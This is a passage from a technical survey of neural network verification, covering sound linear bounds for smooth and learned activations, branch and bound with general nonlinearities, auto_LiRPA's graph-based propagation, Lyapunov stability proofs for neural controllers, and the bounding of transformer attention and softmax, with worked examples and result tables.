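1. Evaluate the function at evenly spaced points in the range, and use a small linear program to find the line or plane with the smallest volume that lies above it at those points.
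2. Search locally for the place where the function rises furthest above this candidate, and shift the candidate up by that amount plus a small margin.
3. Pass the result to dReal, a solver that uses interval arithmetic on smaller and smaller pieces of the range to prove that the function never exceeds the candidate. If the proof fails, shift by another 10⁻⁶ and try again.

Mistakes in the first two steps can at most make the bounds looser, because soundness depends entirely on dReal. Computing a pair of bounds typically takes less than a hundredth of a second, but every neuron needs its own pair.

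Paulsen and Wang compared LinSyn with auto_LiRPA, which broke these activations into elementary operations and bounded each separately. On an MNIST network with GELU, LinSyn raised the certified share from 1% to 72%. With Swish, it raised the share from 34% to 76% but increased the total time from 15 to 796 seconds. On a recurrent network, LinSyn certified 91% and auto_LiRPA 93%. This fits the explanation above, since the factors in this network's products share no variable.

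In *SOL*, Biktairov and Deshmukh (2023) also sample the function, and aim to analyse how close such bounds are to the best possible ones. According to Kern and colleagues, the soundness of SOL depends on a Lipschitz constant, a number that the steepness of the function never exceeds. If the function lies below a line at two neighbouring samples, it cannot rise far above that line between the samples. Checking a finite number of samples and shifting the line slightly is therefore enough to prove the bound for the whole range.

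Both tools return one fixed pair of lines. To tune the slopes as α-CROWN does, they would have to prove a new pair for every neuron after every gradient step. SLiR, the method of Kern and colleagues, avoids this by tuning only the slope and computing the offset from the formula at the start of this section, so every slope it tries gives a sound bound. When it has no formula for the points where the activation has slope m, as with GELU, it first encloses the activation between two piecewise linear functions and uses a Lipschitz constant to prove the enclosure once. It then finds each offset by checking the ends of the linear pieces, which is fast enough to repeat at every gradient step.

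A line of any slope can give a sound bound, but only some slopes are worth trying. If an upper line is steeper than every part of the function's upper convex hull, another valid line is lower everywhere except possibly at one end of the input interval. The same holds if the line is flatter than every part of the hull. For the sigmoid on [−2, 2], the useful upper slopes run from 0.105 to 0.204, the slopes of the tangents at 2 and 0.917. SLiR searches only the useful slopes. Without this restriction, it certified 79 images instead of 86 on one network and 25 instead of 32 on another.

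The table shows how many of 100 images each tool certified on four-layer MNIST networks at ε = 8/255. LogLog is 1 − exp(−eᶻ), Mish is z·tanh(ln(1 + eᶻ)) and LiSHT is z·tanh(z). The "example-guided" tool is a later tool by Paulsen and Wang that computes its rules in advance. The figures for α-CROWN and SLiR were measured after tuning.

| Activation | LinSyn | SOL | Example-guided | α-CROWN | SLiR | Not broken by an attack |
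|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GELU | 72 | 73 | 70 | 70 | 75 | 92 |
| Swish | 76 | 76 | 74 | 47 | 76 | 86 |
| LogLog | 23 | 24 | – | failed | 32 | 85 |
| Mish | – | – | 28 | 6 | 66 | 92 |
| LiSHT | – | – | 11 | 9 | 86 | 95 |

SLiR's largest gains are on functions that α-CROWN still decomposes. Where α-CROWN has a hand-derived rule, as for GELU, its results are close to SLiR's, and on larger sigmoid and tanh networks the two tools certify nearly the same number of images (33 each, and 20 against 21). SLiR's gains over LinSyn and SOL are small except on LogLog. On CIFAR-10 networks with GELU, Swish and LogLog, the numbers of images certified by SLiR and SOL differed by at most one for each activation, and no tool certified any images with LiSHT.

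Tuning also takes time. SLiR needed 5,794 seconds for the GELU images, compared with LinSyn's 1,345, although it had certified 72 of them in 647 seconds before tuning. SLiR's more lasting advantage may be that it makes new activations easier to add. Kern and colleagues count 154 lines of code in SLiR for the one-input functions that both it and α-CROWN support, compared with 1,340 in α-CROWN.

### Learned activations

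A Kolmogorov–Arnold network (KAN) learns its activation functions during training. Each connection between two neurons applies its own function of one variable, often a spline (a smooth curve made of polynomial pieces), and each neuron sums the results. Because these functions aren't known until training ends, a table of hand-derived bounding rules can't cover them.

Interval bounds apply directly to splines, but they are as loose as usual. In *KAN-Robust-Bench*, Meymani and Razavi-Far (2026) take the minimum and maximum of each spline over its input range, then sum the minima and maxima separately.

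Schwartz, Nagesh and colleagues (2026), in *Optimized Piecewise Affine Abstractions of Neural Networks with Learnable Activation Functions*, replace each learned function with a chain of straight pieces plus an error term. More pieces mean a smaller error but a harder verification problem, so the question is where to spend them. For each function, dynamic programming finds the best breakpoints for every possible number of pieces. It tries each end point for the first piece and combines it with the best solution, already computed, for the rest of the range. The method then bounds the error of the whole network by

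S₁e₁ + S₂e₂ + … ,

where eᵢ is the error of function i and Sᵢ limits how much the later layers can magnify it. Distributing a fixed total number of pieces to minimise this sum is a version of the knapsack problem, in which one packs the most valuable items into a bag of limited capacity. Finally, a mixed integer solver bounds the output of the simplified network, with the error terms included.

Schwartz and colleagues tested this on 13 KANs with 20 to about 22,000 parameters, allowing an average of five pieces per function and letting each input vary by 0.01 either way. Compared with using five pieces for every function, the output ranges were narrower on ten networks, equal on one and wider on two. On the largest network, a weather model, the width fell from 0.715 to 0.511, whereas using five pieces for every function had given no improvement over plain intervals.

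These results are not yet strict proofs. The experiments measured each function's error only at 1,000 grid points. Schwartz and colleagues derive a correction for the error between those points, but they considered it negligible and left it out. Verification of another network, with 53,000 parameters, timed out at all but the smallest numbers of pieces. SLiR needs only a Lipschitz constant and should in principle also handle splines, but Kern and colleagues did not test it on KANs.

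### Splitting general nonlinear operations

Unlike a ReLU, a sigmoid never becomes linear, however often we split its range. But its relaxation tightens quickly. The gap between a smooth curve and its chord shrinks with the square of the width, so halving a short range cuts the gap to about a quarter. GenBaB, the method of Shi and colleagues, uses this tightening to extend branch and bound. It splits the range of any value that feeds a nonlinear operation, and enforces the split conditions with multipliers, as β-CROWN does.

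Splitting the value rather than the operation matters when several operations share an input. In the q² example, splitting the range of q at 0 narrows both factors of the product at once, which tightens the planes that bound it.

GenBaB tries to split a range [l, u] at the point p that minimises the total area between the lower and upper bounding lines on [l, p] and [p, u]. If the value feeds several operations, GenBaB adds up their areas. Solving this during the search would be slow, so GenBaB does it beforehand for all ranges within [−5, 5], in steps of 0.01 for functions of one input, and stores the answers in a table. During verification it looks up the nearest entry, or splits in the middle if there is none. Rounding to the nearest entry does not affect soundness, because any split point is valid. Building the table took 49 seconds for a sigmoid network and 112 seconds for a sine network.

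GenBaB also has to choose which value to split. It estimates the output bound after each candidate split without a full backward pass. For each candidate, it recomputes only the lines of the operations that the value feeds directly, which gives a new bound as a linear function of that value. It then replaces the value with linear bounds in terms of the network's input, which it saved during the first pass. BaBSR, the older score for ReLU networks, drops the linear term instead, which makes its estimate cruder.

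Shi and colleagues tested GenBaB on CIFAR-10 networks at ε = 1/255, with up to five minutes of splitting per image. They tested each network on 100 images that plain CROWN could not certify and an attack could not break. The table separates the effect of the new score from that of the precomputed split points.

| Network (layers × neurons) | Tuned bounds, no splitting | BaBSR score, split in the middle | New score, split in the middle | GenBaB |
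|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid, 4 × 100 | 28 | 34 | 57 | 58 |
| Sigmoid, 4 × 500 | 16 | 19 | 24 | 24 |
| Sine, 4 × 100 | 4 | 9 | 56 | 60 |
| Sine, 4 × 500 | 4 | 7 | 21 | 22 |
| GELU, 4 × 100 | 44 | 64 | 74 | 82 |
| GELU, 4 × 500 | 27 | 39 | 36 | 39 |

On the sigmoid and sine networks, nearly all of the gain comes from choosing which value to split. The choice of split points matters more for GELU. On the wide GELU network, the simpler version did as well as the full method, and the new score alone did slightly worse.

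Splitting helps less when the initial bounds are very loose. On two of eight MNIST networks with sigmoid or tanh, GenBaB certified no more images than tuned bounds alone, possibly because those networks were not trained for robustness. A larger perturbation set can also make splitting less effective. At ε = 8/255, splitting raised the number of certified images only from 34 to 35 for the small GELU network, but from 2 to 22 for the small sine network.

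GenBaB was also applied to a problem whose nonlinear operations lie partly outside the network. A network produces an operating plan for electric power plants, and the verifier must prove that the plan satisfies the physical constraints of the grid, which contain sines, products and squares. An attack found a counterexample to one of the 23 instances. Of the other 22, tuned bounds alone proved 16, splitting only the ReLUs proved up to 21, and GenBaB proved all 22.

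## Extending bound propagation to arbitrary computation graphs

The backward pass described so far assumes a chain of layers, but most modern architectures branch and rejoin. Until 2020, researchers derived and programmed the bounds separately for each architecture, including residual, graph and recurrent networks and transformers. *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (Xu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) compares this to programming each new network's gradients by hand before automatic differentiation. The paper's library, auto_LiRPA, computes bounds for any network whose operations it has rules for.

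### Bounds on a graph

A computation graph represents a function as an acyclic network of elementary operations. For example, ReLU(2x − 1) + 3 has four operations: multiply by 2, subtract 1, apply the ReLU, and add 3. To find an upper bound on the output, the algorithm keeps a coefficient for every node and one running constant.

1. Give the output node the coefficient 1 and every other node 0.
2. Pick a node for which all the nodes that use its result are finished.
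3. Apply the rule for its operation, which replaces the node's term with a linear function of the operation's inputs that is at least as large.
4. Add the new coefficients to those the inputs already have, and add the new constant to the running one.
5. Repeat until only the network's inputs have coefficients, then concretise as before.

Xu and colleagues prove that at every stage, the weighted sum of the node values plus the constant is an upper bound on the output, just as in a chain of layers.

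In a residual block, a skip connection adds the block's input to the output of its layers. The quantity w = a₁ + a₂ − x₁ from the running example has this structure, except that it subtracts the input. The table shows the coefficients after each step, using the upper line z/2 + 1 for both ReLUs.

| Finished node | a₁ | a₂ | z₁ | z₂ | x₁ | x₂ | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
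| a₁ and a₂ | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| z₁ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | −1/2 | 1/2 | 2 |
| z₂ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The coefficient of x₁ starts at −1 because of the skip connection, and the two paths through the ReLUs bring it back to 0. The result is w ≤ 2. Bounding the two branches separately would give a₁ + a₂ ≤ 3 and −x₁ ≤ 1, so w ≤ 4, and IBP gives 5. (The true maximum is 1, because w equals the larger of |x₁| and |x₂|.)

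The order in step 2 affects how tight the bounds are. Suppose two branches use the same unstable neuron a, with input range [−2, 2], and the network later subtracts one branch from the other, so that a cancels. If the algorithm relaxed a once for each branch, it would use the upper line for one copy and the lower line for the other, and the upper bound on a − a would be at best 1. Because the algorithm adds both contributions before relaxing a, the total coefficient is 0 and the relaxation introduces no error. The algorithm also visits each node only once, whereas following every path separately would double the work with each residual block.

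### Where the hidden ranges come from

The rules for nonlinear operations still need the range of each operation's inputs, and computing these ranges takes most of the time. Besides the backward mode, auto_LiRPA has a forward mode, which gives every node linear bounds in terms of the network's inputs and updates them layer by layer. The two modes can be combined. The table compares them on a small example by Xu and colleagues, a network with two inputs and two hidden layers of two ReLUs each. All lower slopes are set to 0.

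| Mode | Approximate computation | Output range |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | about two ordinary passes | [−56, 32] |
| Forward | one pass per perturbed input | [−56, 24.3] |
| IBP for hidden ranges, then backward | one pass per output | [−42, 24.3] |
| Backward throughout | one pass per neuron that needs a range | [−42, 24.3] |

The forward mode loses precision because it bounds each neuron without accounting for how later layers combine them. The last two rows agree only because IBP's ranges happen to produce the same relaxations in this small network. In deeper networks, IBP's ranges are usually much wider, so the fast combination gives looser bounds.

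According to its documentation, auto_LiRPA now also includes α-CROWN, β-CROWN, GenBaB and the cutting planes of GCP-CROWN.

### What a new layer requires

To find out how hard a new architecture will be to verify, we can sort its operations into four kinds.

| Kind of operation | Examples | What the verifier needs | Relaxation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | convolution, transposed convolution, average pooling, batch normalisation at inference, residual addition | the same transposed operation that gradients use | none |
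| Elementwise nonlinear | ReLU, GELU, sine | two lines for any input range | grows with the range |
| Nonlinear with several variable inputs | product, division, maximum | a lower and an upper plane | often large if the inputs depend on each other |
| Data-dependent control flow | branches, loops that stop when a result converges | possibly no rule exists | – |

Batch normalisation is linear only after training, when it subtracts a stored mean and divides by a stored standard deviation. During training it computes both from the current batch, which involves squares, a square root and a division.

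Whether an operation is linear also depends on which quantities can vary. Multiplying by a fixed weight matrix is linear, but attention in transformers multiplies two matrices that both depend on the input, so it needs the McCormick planes from the last section. Multiplying by a weight matrix needs them too if both the weights and the values they multiply can vary. Xu and colleagues used this to bound how far a network's loss can rise when its weights move slightly, and trained small classifiers to keep that rise low.

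Control flow is harder because a computation graph has a fixed set of nodes. Suppose a program returns x₁ if x₂ is positive and −x₁ otherwise. A common way to export a program is to run it once and record the operations. If that run has x₂ = 0.5, the exported graph always returns x₁. A verifier can then prove things about the graph that are false for the program. *TORCHLEAN* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) describes this risk and avoids the export step by running, differentiating and bounding the same graph inside the proof assistant Lean. Sometimes the user can rewrite the program instead, for example by verifying separate graphs for x₂ > 0 and x₂ ≤ 0, or by unrolling a loop with a fixed number of steps.

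According to auto_LiRPA's *Custom Operators*, users can add an unsupported operation by defining it as a single node, writing a class with its bounding rules, and registering that class under the operation's name. The soundness proof assumes that every rule is correct, so one wrong rule can invalidate every certificate that relies on it.

### A sound rule may give a useless bound

Xu and colleagues tested three bounding methods, all using sound rules, on two ordinarily trained networks that judge whether a film review is positive. An LSTM, a recurrent network that reads a sentence word by word, classified 84.9% of the test sentences correctly, but no method certified more than 0.6% when one word could change to a synonym. A transformer had 82.0% accuracy, and the best method certified 65.0% for one substitution and 38.7% for six.

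Depth is one likely reason for the LSTM's failure. The LSTM applies the same nonlinear operations for every word, and each relaxation widens the ranges for the next, making that one looser. Training against the bounds raised the certified share substantially, to about 77% even for six substitutions.

Memory is the other limit. To bound every neuron in one layer, a backward pass stores a coefficient for each pair of neurons, one from that layer and one from the layer the pass has reached. Between two convolutional layers that each have 32 channels of 32 × 32 neurons, that is about a billion coefficients, or more than 4 gigabytes for one image. Each neuron in a convolutional layer depends on only a small patch of the layer before, so the software can store coefficients for just that patch. But the patches grow as the pass moves back through more layers.

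Training with these bounds takes even more memory because it processes many images at once. For ResNeXt, a branching image classifier, Xu and colleagues measured 4.7 gigabytes for ordinary training, 11.3 for IBP and 43.7 for linear bounds on all ten classes, even though IBP computed the hidden ranges. The same linear bounds on DenseNet, whose layers have many skip connections, needed more memory than four graphics cards had. Loss fusion, which bounds the training loss directly instead of each class, reduced the memory to 18.6 gigabytes for ResNeXt and 27.5 for DenseNet.

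### Verifying a radio decoder

Le, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding*, verified a network that rebuilds images from noisy radio signals. In joint source-channel coding, an encoder network turns an image directly into radio symbols, and a decoder network turns the received symbols back into an image. They aimed to bound the decoder's average absolute pixel error over a set of possible disturbances. If r is the error in a pixel, then |r| = ReLU(r) + ReLU(−r), so the error measure can be part of the graph.

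The decoder uses PReLU, which returns z for positive inputs and az for negative ones, with a learned slope a. The ReLU's lines are unsound here: if a is positive, az falls below the lower line 0 for negative z. Le and colleagues derived a new rule for a ≤ 1. The upper line joins (l, al) and (u, u), and the lower line passes through the origin with any slope from a to 1. For a = 1/4 and the range [−2, 2], this gives

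αz ≤ PReLU(z) ≤ 0.625z + 0.75, with α between 1/4 and 1.

A verifier for general graphs doesn't strictly need this rule, however, because

PReLU(z) = az + (1 − a)·ReLU(z).

This is a small residual block, and relaxing its ReLU in the usual way gives the same lines. It also works when a is greater than 1.

The decoder's transposed convolutions enlarge the image by placing a scaled copy of a kernel for each input pixel. They are linear, so in principle they are easy to bound, but Le and colleagues considered an efficient implementation too difficult and replaced them. Their decoder copies each pixel into a larger block and then applies an ordinary convolution. They prove that this combination is a restricted form of transposed convolution. The certificates therefore apply to a retrained decoder, not the original one. The change lowered image quality by at most 0.35 decibels, whereas replacing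 PReLU with ReLU lowered it by 1.78 to 2.22 decibels. Le and colleagues write that existing verifiers don't support transposed convolution, but Li and colleagues list it as supported by α,β-CROWN, so the replacement may have been unnecessary.

The radio channel rotates the phase of all symbols by the same small unknown angle. If each symbol gets its own interval, the verifier must also cover impossible cases in which symbols rotate by different angles. In a more widely useful change, Le and colleagues made the rotation itself an input, described by two numbers, and added a linear layer that applies it to every symbol. On the smallest decoder, allowing up to 10 degrees of rotation raised the error bound from 0.32 to 0.52 with separate intervals, but only to 0.33 with the shared rotation.

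None of this was enough for the largest decoder, which has five layers and about 143,000 parameters. Its error bound exceeded 1 at every noise level, which is useless if pixel values run from 0 to 1. Le and colleagues then retrained it with a penalty on its Lipschitz constant to make it amplify input changes less. After retraining, the bound with noise alone fell to between 0.08 and 0.85, depending on the noise level, but image quality dropped by 2.01 decibels. They also tested 350 combinations of image, noise level and error threshold with up to 10 degrees of rotation. Before retraining, no method certified any of them. Afterwards, linear bounds certified 19 with separate intervals and 192 with the shared rotation, while IBP still certified none. Tuning the slopes with α-CROWN certified no more.

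In a test with real radios, the worst error over 300 transmissions was 0.082, below the largest certified bound of 0.128. However, the certificate covers only noise inside a box. Le and colleagues give the example of a box that extends three standard deviations in each direction. Each noise value falls inside this box 99.7% of the time, but all 512 values do so together only about a quarter of the time.

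### Proving that a controller is stable

In control problems, the graph contains a system's equations of motion as well as a neural network. A controller takes the system's state x, such as a pendulum's angle and speed, and outputs an action. The system then moves to a new state g(x), where g combines the controller with the equations of motion. We want to prove that the system eventually settles at a target state.

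Nobody can check every trajectory forever, but a Lyapunov function V reduces the problem to single steps. V works like a measure of energy: it is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and falls at every step. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, train V together with the controller and choose its form so that the first two properties always hold. To verify the third, they fix a box B around the target, a level ρ and a rate κ between 0 and 1, and prove that every x in B satisfies

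V(x) ≥ ρ, or [ V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) and g(x) ∈ B ].

If a state in B has V(x) < ρ, the next state is also in B and has a smaller V, so the same argument applies again. After t steps, V is at most (1 − κ)ᵗ times its initial value, so the system converges to the target. All such starting states therefore belong to the region of attraction, the set of states from which the system converges to the target.

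Earlier methods required V to fall throughout B and then kept only the largest region V(x) < ρ that fits inside B. In an example from Yang and colleagues, g(x) = 0.9x, V(x) = x₁² + x₂² and B = [−1, 1] × [−1, 1]. The earlier methods certify only the disc of radius 1, about 79% of the square, while the new condition certifies the whole square.

α,β-CROWN bounds both alternatives on the same graph, for which Yang and colleagues added rules for trigonometric functions. A box is finished if one alternative holds everywhere in it. Otherwise the verifier splits the box.

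The inequality is hardest to verify at the target, where both sides are zero. In one dimension, with g(x) = 0.9x, V(x) = x² and κ = 0.1, the verifier must show that 0.81x² − 0.9x² ≤ 0. If it relaxes the two squares separately on a box [0, h], the best upper bound is about 0.18h². This bound shrinks with every split but never reaches zero. With V(x) = |x| the problem disappears, because splitting at 0 makes everything linear. Yang and colleagues use a V built from absolute values for some systems and adjust the splitting rule to favour cuts at the target. Li and colleagues instead allow a tiny tolerance in one example.

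Yang and colleagues report the first formal stability proofs for neural controllers that receive only sensor readings instead of the full state. A second network estimates the state, and its estimation error becomes part of the verifier's input, which doubles the number of variables. They verified such controllers for a pendulum and a quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) that moves in two dimensions.

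They trained these controllers by searching for states that violate the condition and correcting the networks there. That removes violations but doesn't make the bounds tight. Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, trained on the bounds themselves. They divided B into small boxes, penalised every box where the bound failed, and split those boxes further as training went on. The final verification could then start from these boxes. They compare their quadrotor results with those of Yang and colleagues as follows.

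| What the controller sees | Verification time, Yang and colleagues | Verification time, Shi and colleagues | Growth of the certified region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full state | 1.1 hours | 49 seconds | 16-fold |
| Sensor readings | 8.9 hours | 0.8 hours | 164-fold |

These proofs assume that the equations of motion are exactly right. To allow for disturbances such as wind, Li and colleagues add a disturbance w as another input to the graph. V may then end each step up to ψ(w) higher than its usual decrease would leave it. If ψ(w) never exceeds κρ, V can't climb above ρ, so the system stays in the certified region, although it may no longer settle exactly at the target.

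For systems that change continuously, the condition involves the gradient of V instead of its value after one step. auto_LiRPA adds nodes to the graph to compute this gradient, then bounds them like any others. The verifier must also show that the system never moves outwards across the edge of B from a state in the region. In practice, Li and colleagues leave out a small area around the target, so the proof guarantees that the system enters that area and stays there, but not that it reaches the target exactly.

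## Transformers

A transformer processes a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or patches of an image. It turns each token into a vector, called its embedding, and then passes the vectors through a stack of blocks that update them. Each block has a small feed-forward network, which treats every token separately, and an attention layer, which moves information between tokens. The methods described so far can bound the feed-forward network, but attention is much harder to bound because it multiplies quantities that all depend on the input.

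### Where one attention block loosens the bounds

To update token i, attention computes a query vector qᵢ for that token, and a key vector kⱼ and a value vector vⱼ for every token j. All of these are affine functions of the tokens' current vectors. With m entries per query, the output for token i is

sⱼ = qᵢ·kⱼ/√m

aⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + …)

oᵢ = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + …

The second line is the softmax function, which turns the scores sⱼ into positive attention weights aⱼ that add up to 1. A layer usually has several heads, each with its own queries, keys and values.

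The first loss of precision comes from the product of query and key. Take the running example's z₁ as a query with one entry and z₂ as a key with one entry, so that q = x₁ + x₂ and k = x₁ − x₂. Their product is x₁² − x₂², which lies between −1 and 1. Both q and k range over [−2, 2], so interval arithmetic gives [−4, 4]. The two upper McCormick planes are

qk ≤ 2q − 2k + 4 = 4x₂ + 4

qk ≤ −2q + 2k + 4 = −4x₂ + 4

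Each of them allows a value of 8, twice the interval bound. Their average is the constant 4, which only matches the interval bound. A real attention score sums many such products, for example 64 in GPT-2.

Softmax loses precision next. Suppose there are three tokens whose scores can each lie anywhere in [−1, 1]. If we bound the numerator and the denominator separately, a weight can apparently reach 2.46, because exp(sⱼ) appears in both and interval arithmetic makes it large above the line and small below it. Dividing through by exp(sⱼ) avoids this:

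aⱼ = 1 / (1 + the sum of exp(sₖ − sⱼ) over all k ≠ j).

Each weight then gets its exact range, [0.063, 0.787].

Even exact ranges for the weights do not give tight bounds on the weights' product with the values. If the three values are fixed at 10, 11 and 12, the output is a weighted average and must lie between 10 and 12. Bounding the three products separately and adding the results gives [2.1, 26.0], because this calculation omits the constraint that the weights sum to 1. Including the constraint raises the lower bound to 10.28, and the true minimum is 10.32. In a real network the values also vary, so each aⱼvⱼ is another product of two perturbed quantities.

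Most transformers also apply layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of a token's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and then scales and shifts the result. For a two-entry vector with h₁ in [0.5, 1.5] and h₂ in [−1.5, −0.5], the result of the division is always exactly (1, −1). Interval arithmetic, however, puts the mean in [−0.5, 0.5], so h₁ minus the mean lies in [0, 2] and h₂ minus the mean in [−2, 0]. These intervals allow a standard deviation of zero, so the quotient has no finite bound. Real networks add a tiny constant to the variance, which makes the bound finite but still too wide to be useful. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports intervals about 10¹⁵ wide on BERT-tiny, a language model with two layers and 4.4 million parameters.

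However loose the earlier bounds are, no entry of a normalised vector with d entries can exceed √(d − 1) in size, because the entries have mean zero and their squares add up to at most d. For GPT-2's vectors of 768 entries, this limit is about 27.7 before scaling.

### The first transformer verifiers

*Robustness Verification for Transformers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduced CROWN-BaF, the first verifier for transformers. It splits softmax into exponentials, a reciprocal and a product, and relaxes each in turn. For products, it always uses the same one of the two available planes.

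The "BaF" in CROWN-BaF stands for backward and forward. A purely backward pass is slow on transformers because a single attention layer connects each token to all the others, so the pass for each hidden neuron must carry coefficients for every token through all the earlier layers. Forward bounds need coefficients only for the inputs that can change, which are few when only one or two words vary. CROWN-BaF therefore uses forward bounds for the attention layers and backward passes for the layers in between, where tokens don't mix.

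The CROWN-BaF paper also removes the division by the standard deviation from layer normalisation, which makes the operation linear, so it needs no relaxation. The altered networks were about as accurate as ordinary ones and much easier to certify, but their certificates don't apply to a transformer with standard layer normalisation. The experiments covered sentiment classifiers with up to three layers and perturbed the embeddings of one or two words. CROWN-BaF's bounds were much tighter than IBP's.

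DeepT, which Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues presented in *Fast and Precise Certification of Transformers* (2021), goes forward with zonotopes. An ordinary zonotope lets each error term vary independently, so it fits an ℓ∞ box but not an ℓ₁ or ℓ₂ ball. DeepT's multi-norm zonotope has the form

centre + Aφ + Bε, with ‖φ‖ₚ ≤ 1 and every εⱼ in [−1, 1].

The terms in φ describe the original perturbation, and those in ε represent the errors that later relaxations add. If the running example's inputs range over the disc x₁² + x₂² ≤ 1, the bounds on z₁ = φ₁ + φ₂ are exact, at ±√2. An ordinary zonotope would have to enclose the disc in a square, which gives ±2. DeepT also uses the rewritten form of softmax and the condition that the weights add up to 1. Its average certified radii were up to 28 times as large as CROWN-BaF's, and it handled networks with up to 12 layers, though these were narrow.

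Wei, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification*, replaced the linear bounds on softmax with curved ones. For a lower bound on aⱼ, they keep the numerator exp(sⱼ) and replace each exponential in the denominator with its chord. An exponential divided by a positive linear function is convex, so a convex optimiser can use this bound directly, and a linear verifier can use any of its tangents. The upper bound starts from the logarithm,

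log aⱼ = sⱼ − log(exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + …),

which is a concave function of the scores. Replacing the final exponential with its chord keeps it concave. These bounds are tighter than CROWN-BaF's linear ones, but the effect on a whole network can be small. In a later test on a three-layer sentiment classifier, they raised the proven margin by an average of 1.2%.

### Better planes for the products

That test comes from Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, who work on the products instead. Call the two upper planes p₁ and p₂. The smaller of the two is a valid bound everywhere and tighter than either, but it isn't linear. It can, however, be written with a ReLU:

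min(p₁, p₂) = p₁ − ReLU(p₁ − p₂).

Because of the minus sign, an upper bound on the product needs only a lower line for the ReLU, which can be α(p₁ − p₂) with any α between 0 and 1. Substituting it gives

qk ≤ (1 − α)p₁ + αp₂.

With α = 0 this is CROWN-BaF's plane, and with α = 1 it is the other one. In the example above, both of these values give 8, while α = 1/2 gives 4. The ReLU form lets existing methods for choosing ReLU slopes apply to products, but the resulting bound isn't new, since GenBaB already tunes the same mixture of planes.

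Liu and colleagues tested choosing α by gradient steps, as α-CROWN does, and by DeepPoly's area rule. The two planes always tie under the area rule, and they also enclose equal volumes, because the published formula gives the ReLU an input range that is symmetric around zero. The gains reported for the rule must come from how the program breaks ties, or from input ranges that it computes differently from the published formula.

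The tests covered ten sentiment classifiers, with 140 verification tasks each. Eight had one to six layers, a width of 512 and no division in layer normalisation. The other two were versions of TinyBERT, a compact four-layer language model. In each task, the embedding of one word could move within an ℓ₁ ball, and the verifier searched for the largest radius it could certify. The new bounds hardly helped on one-layer networks. On six-layer networks, the rule certified radii up to 1.8 times as large as CROWN-BaF's, and tuning certified radii up to 3.6 times as large. The largest gain on TinyBERT was about 2.7-fold. Tuning did worse than CROWN-BaF on only one task, but it took far longer, as these average times for film reviews show.

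| Network | CROWN-BaF | Area rule | Tuned α |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 0.06 s | 0.09 s | 5.8 s |
| 3 layers | 1.05 s | 1.76 s | 102 s |
| 6 layers | 11.4 s | 12.6 s | 974 s |
| TinyBERT, 4 layers | 4.3 s | 5.3 s | 281 s |

The 3.6-fold gain is a best case. Liu and colleagues compared the proven margins at a fixed radius on a three-layer network. Tuned planes improved the margin by 0.46% on average, less than the convex softmax bounds did. Using both improved it by 1.61%, almost exactly the sum of the separate gains, so the two methods seem to remove different errors.

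### Solving softmax exactly over a box of scores

Verifiers usually bound the softmax weights first and combine them with the values afterwards. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *Vertex-Softmax*, do both in one step. When a backward pass reaches an attention row with K tokens, it knows a range [lⱼ, uⱼ] for each score and a coefficient cⱼ for each weight, which it gets by bounding the values. It needs the minimum of

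c₁a₁ + c₂a₂ + … + c_K a_K

over all scores in those ranges. The theorem is that this minimum can be found exactly by checking K + 1 points. Sort the coefficients from smallest to largest. For some number m between 0 and K, the minimum occurs where the m tokens with the smallest coefficients have their highest scores and all the others have their lowest.

The proof starts by varying one yⱼ = exp(sⱼ) while the others stay fixed. The objective then has the form (cⱼyⱼ + A)/(yⱼ + D), which is monotonic in yⱼ, so moving yⱼ to one end of its range never increases the objective. The minimum ρ is therefore attained at one of the 2ᴷ corners, where every score is at an end of its range. Because the output is a weighted average, giving more weight to a token at that corner lowers the output if cⱼ < ρ and raises it if cⱼ > ρ. All tokens with cⱼ < ρ must therefore have their highest scores, and all those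 with cⱼ > ρ their lowest.

For the three tokens with values 10, 11 and 12, the four candidates are 11, 10.32, 10.60 and 11. The minimum is 10.32, which occurs when only the token with value 10 has a high score. Sorting accounts for most of the operations, so their number grows as K log K. No sound method that uses only the coefficients and the separate score ranges can give a better bound.

The table shows how much this improves certification on small image classifiers. The first three networks use one attention layer and a linear classifier, and the fourth adds a feed-forward network. The last three rows give comparisons on smaller test blocks.

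| Network | ε | CROWN | With Vertex-Softmax | α-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0 or 1, 16 patches | 0.03 | 20.3% | 77.8% | – |
| MNIST, 0 or 1, 49 patches | 0.03 | 46.5% | 92.5% | – |
| MNIST, ten digits, 16 patches | 0.02 | 3.3% | 12.9% | – |
| Fashion-MNIST, full block | 0.02 | 5.6% | 14.0% | – |
| Attention block, 4 tokens of width 32 | 0.03 | 8.3% | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| Block with skip connection | 0.03 | 31.3% | 33.7% | 41.0% |
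| Block with skip connection | 0.05 | 0.0% | 16.3% | 6.7% |

(The MNIST rows count only images that the network classifies correctly. The Fashion-MNIST row counts all images, of which the network gets 70.8% right.)

On the block with four tokens, branch and bound certified 29.2% of cases when given ten minutes per case, while Vertex-Softmax took 0.04 seconds per case. The comparison with α-CROWN is more mixed. Its tuned slopes still do better on the block with a skip connection at the smaller radius, presumably because softmax is not the main source of error there.

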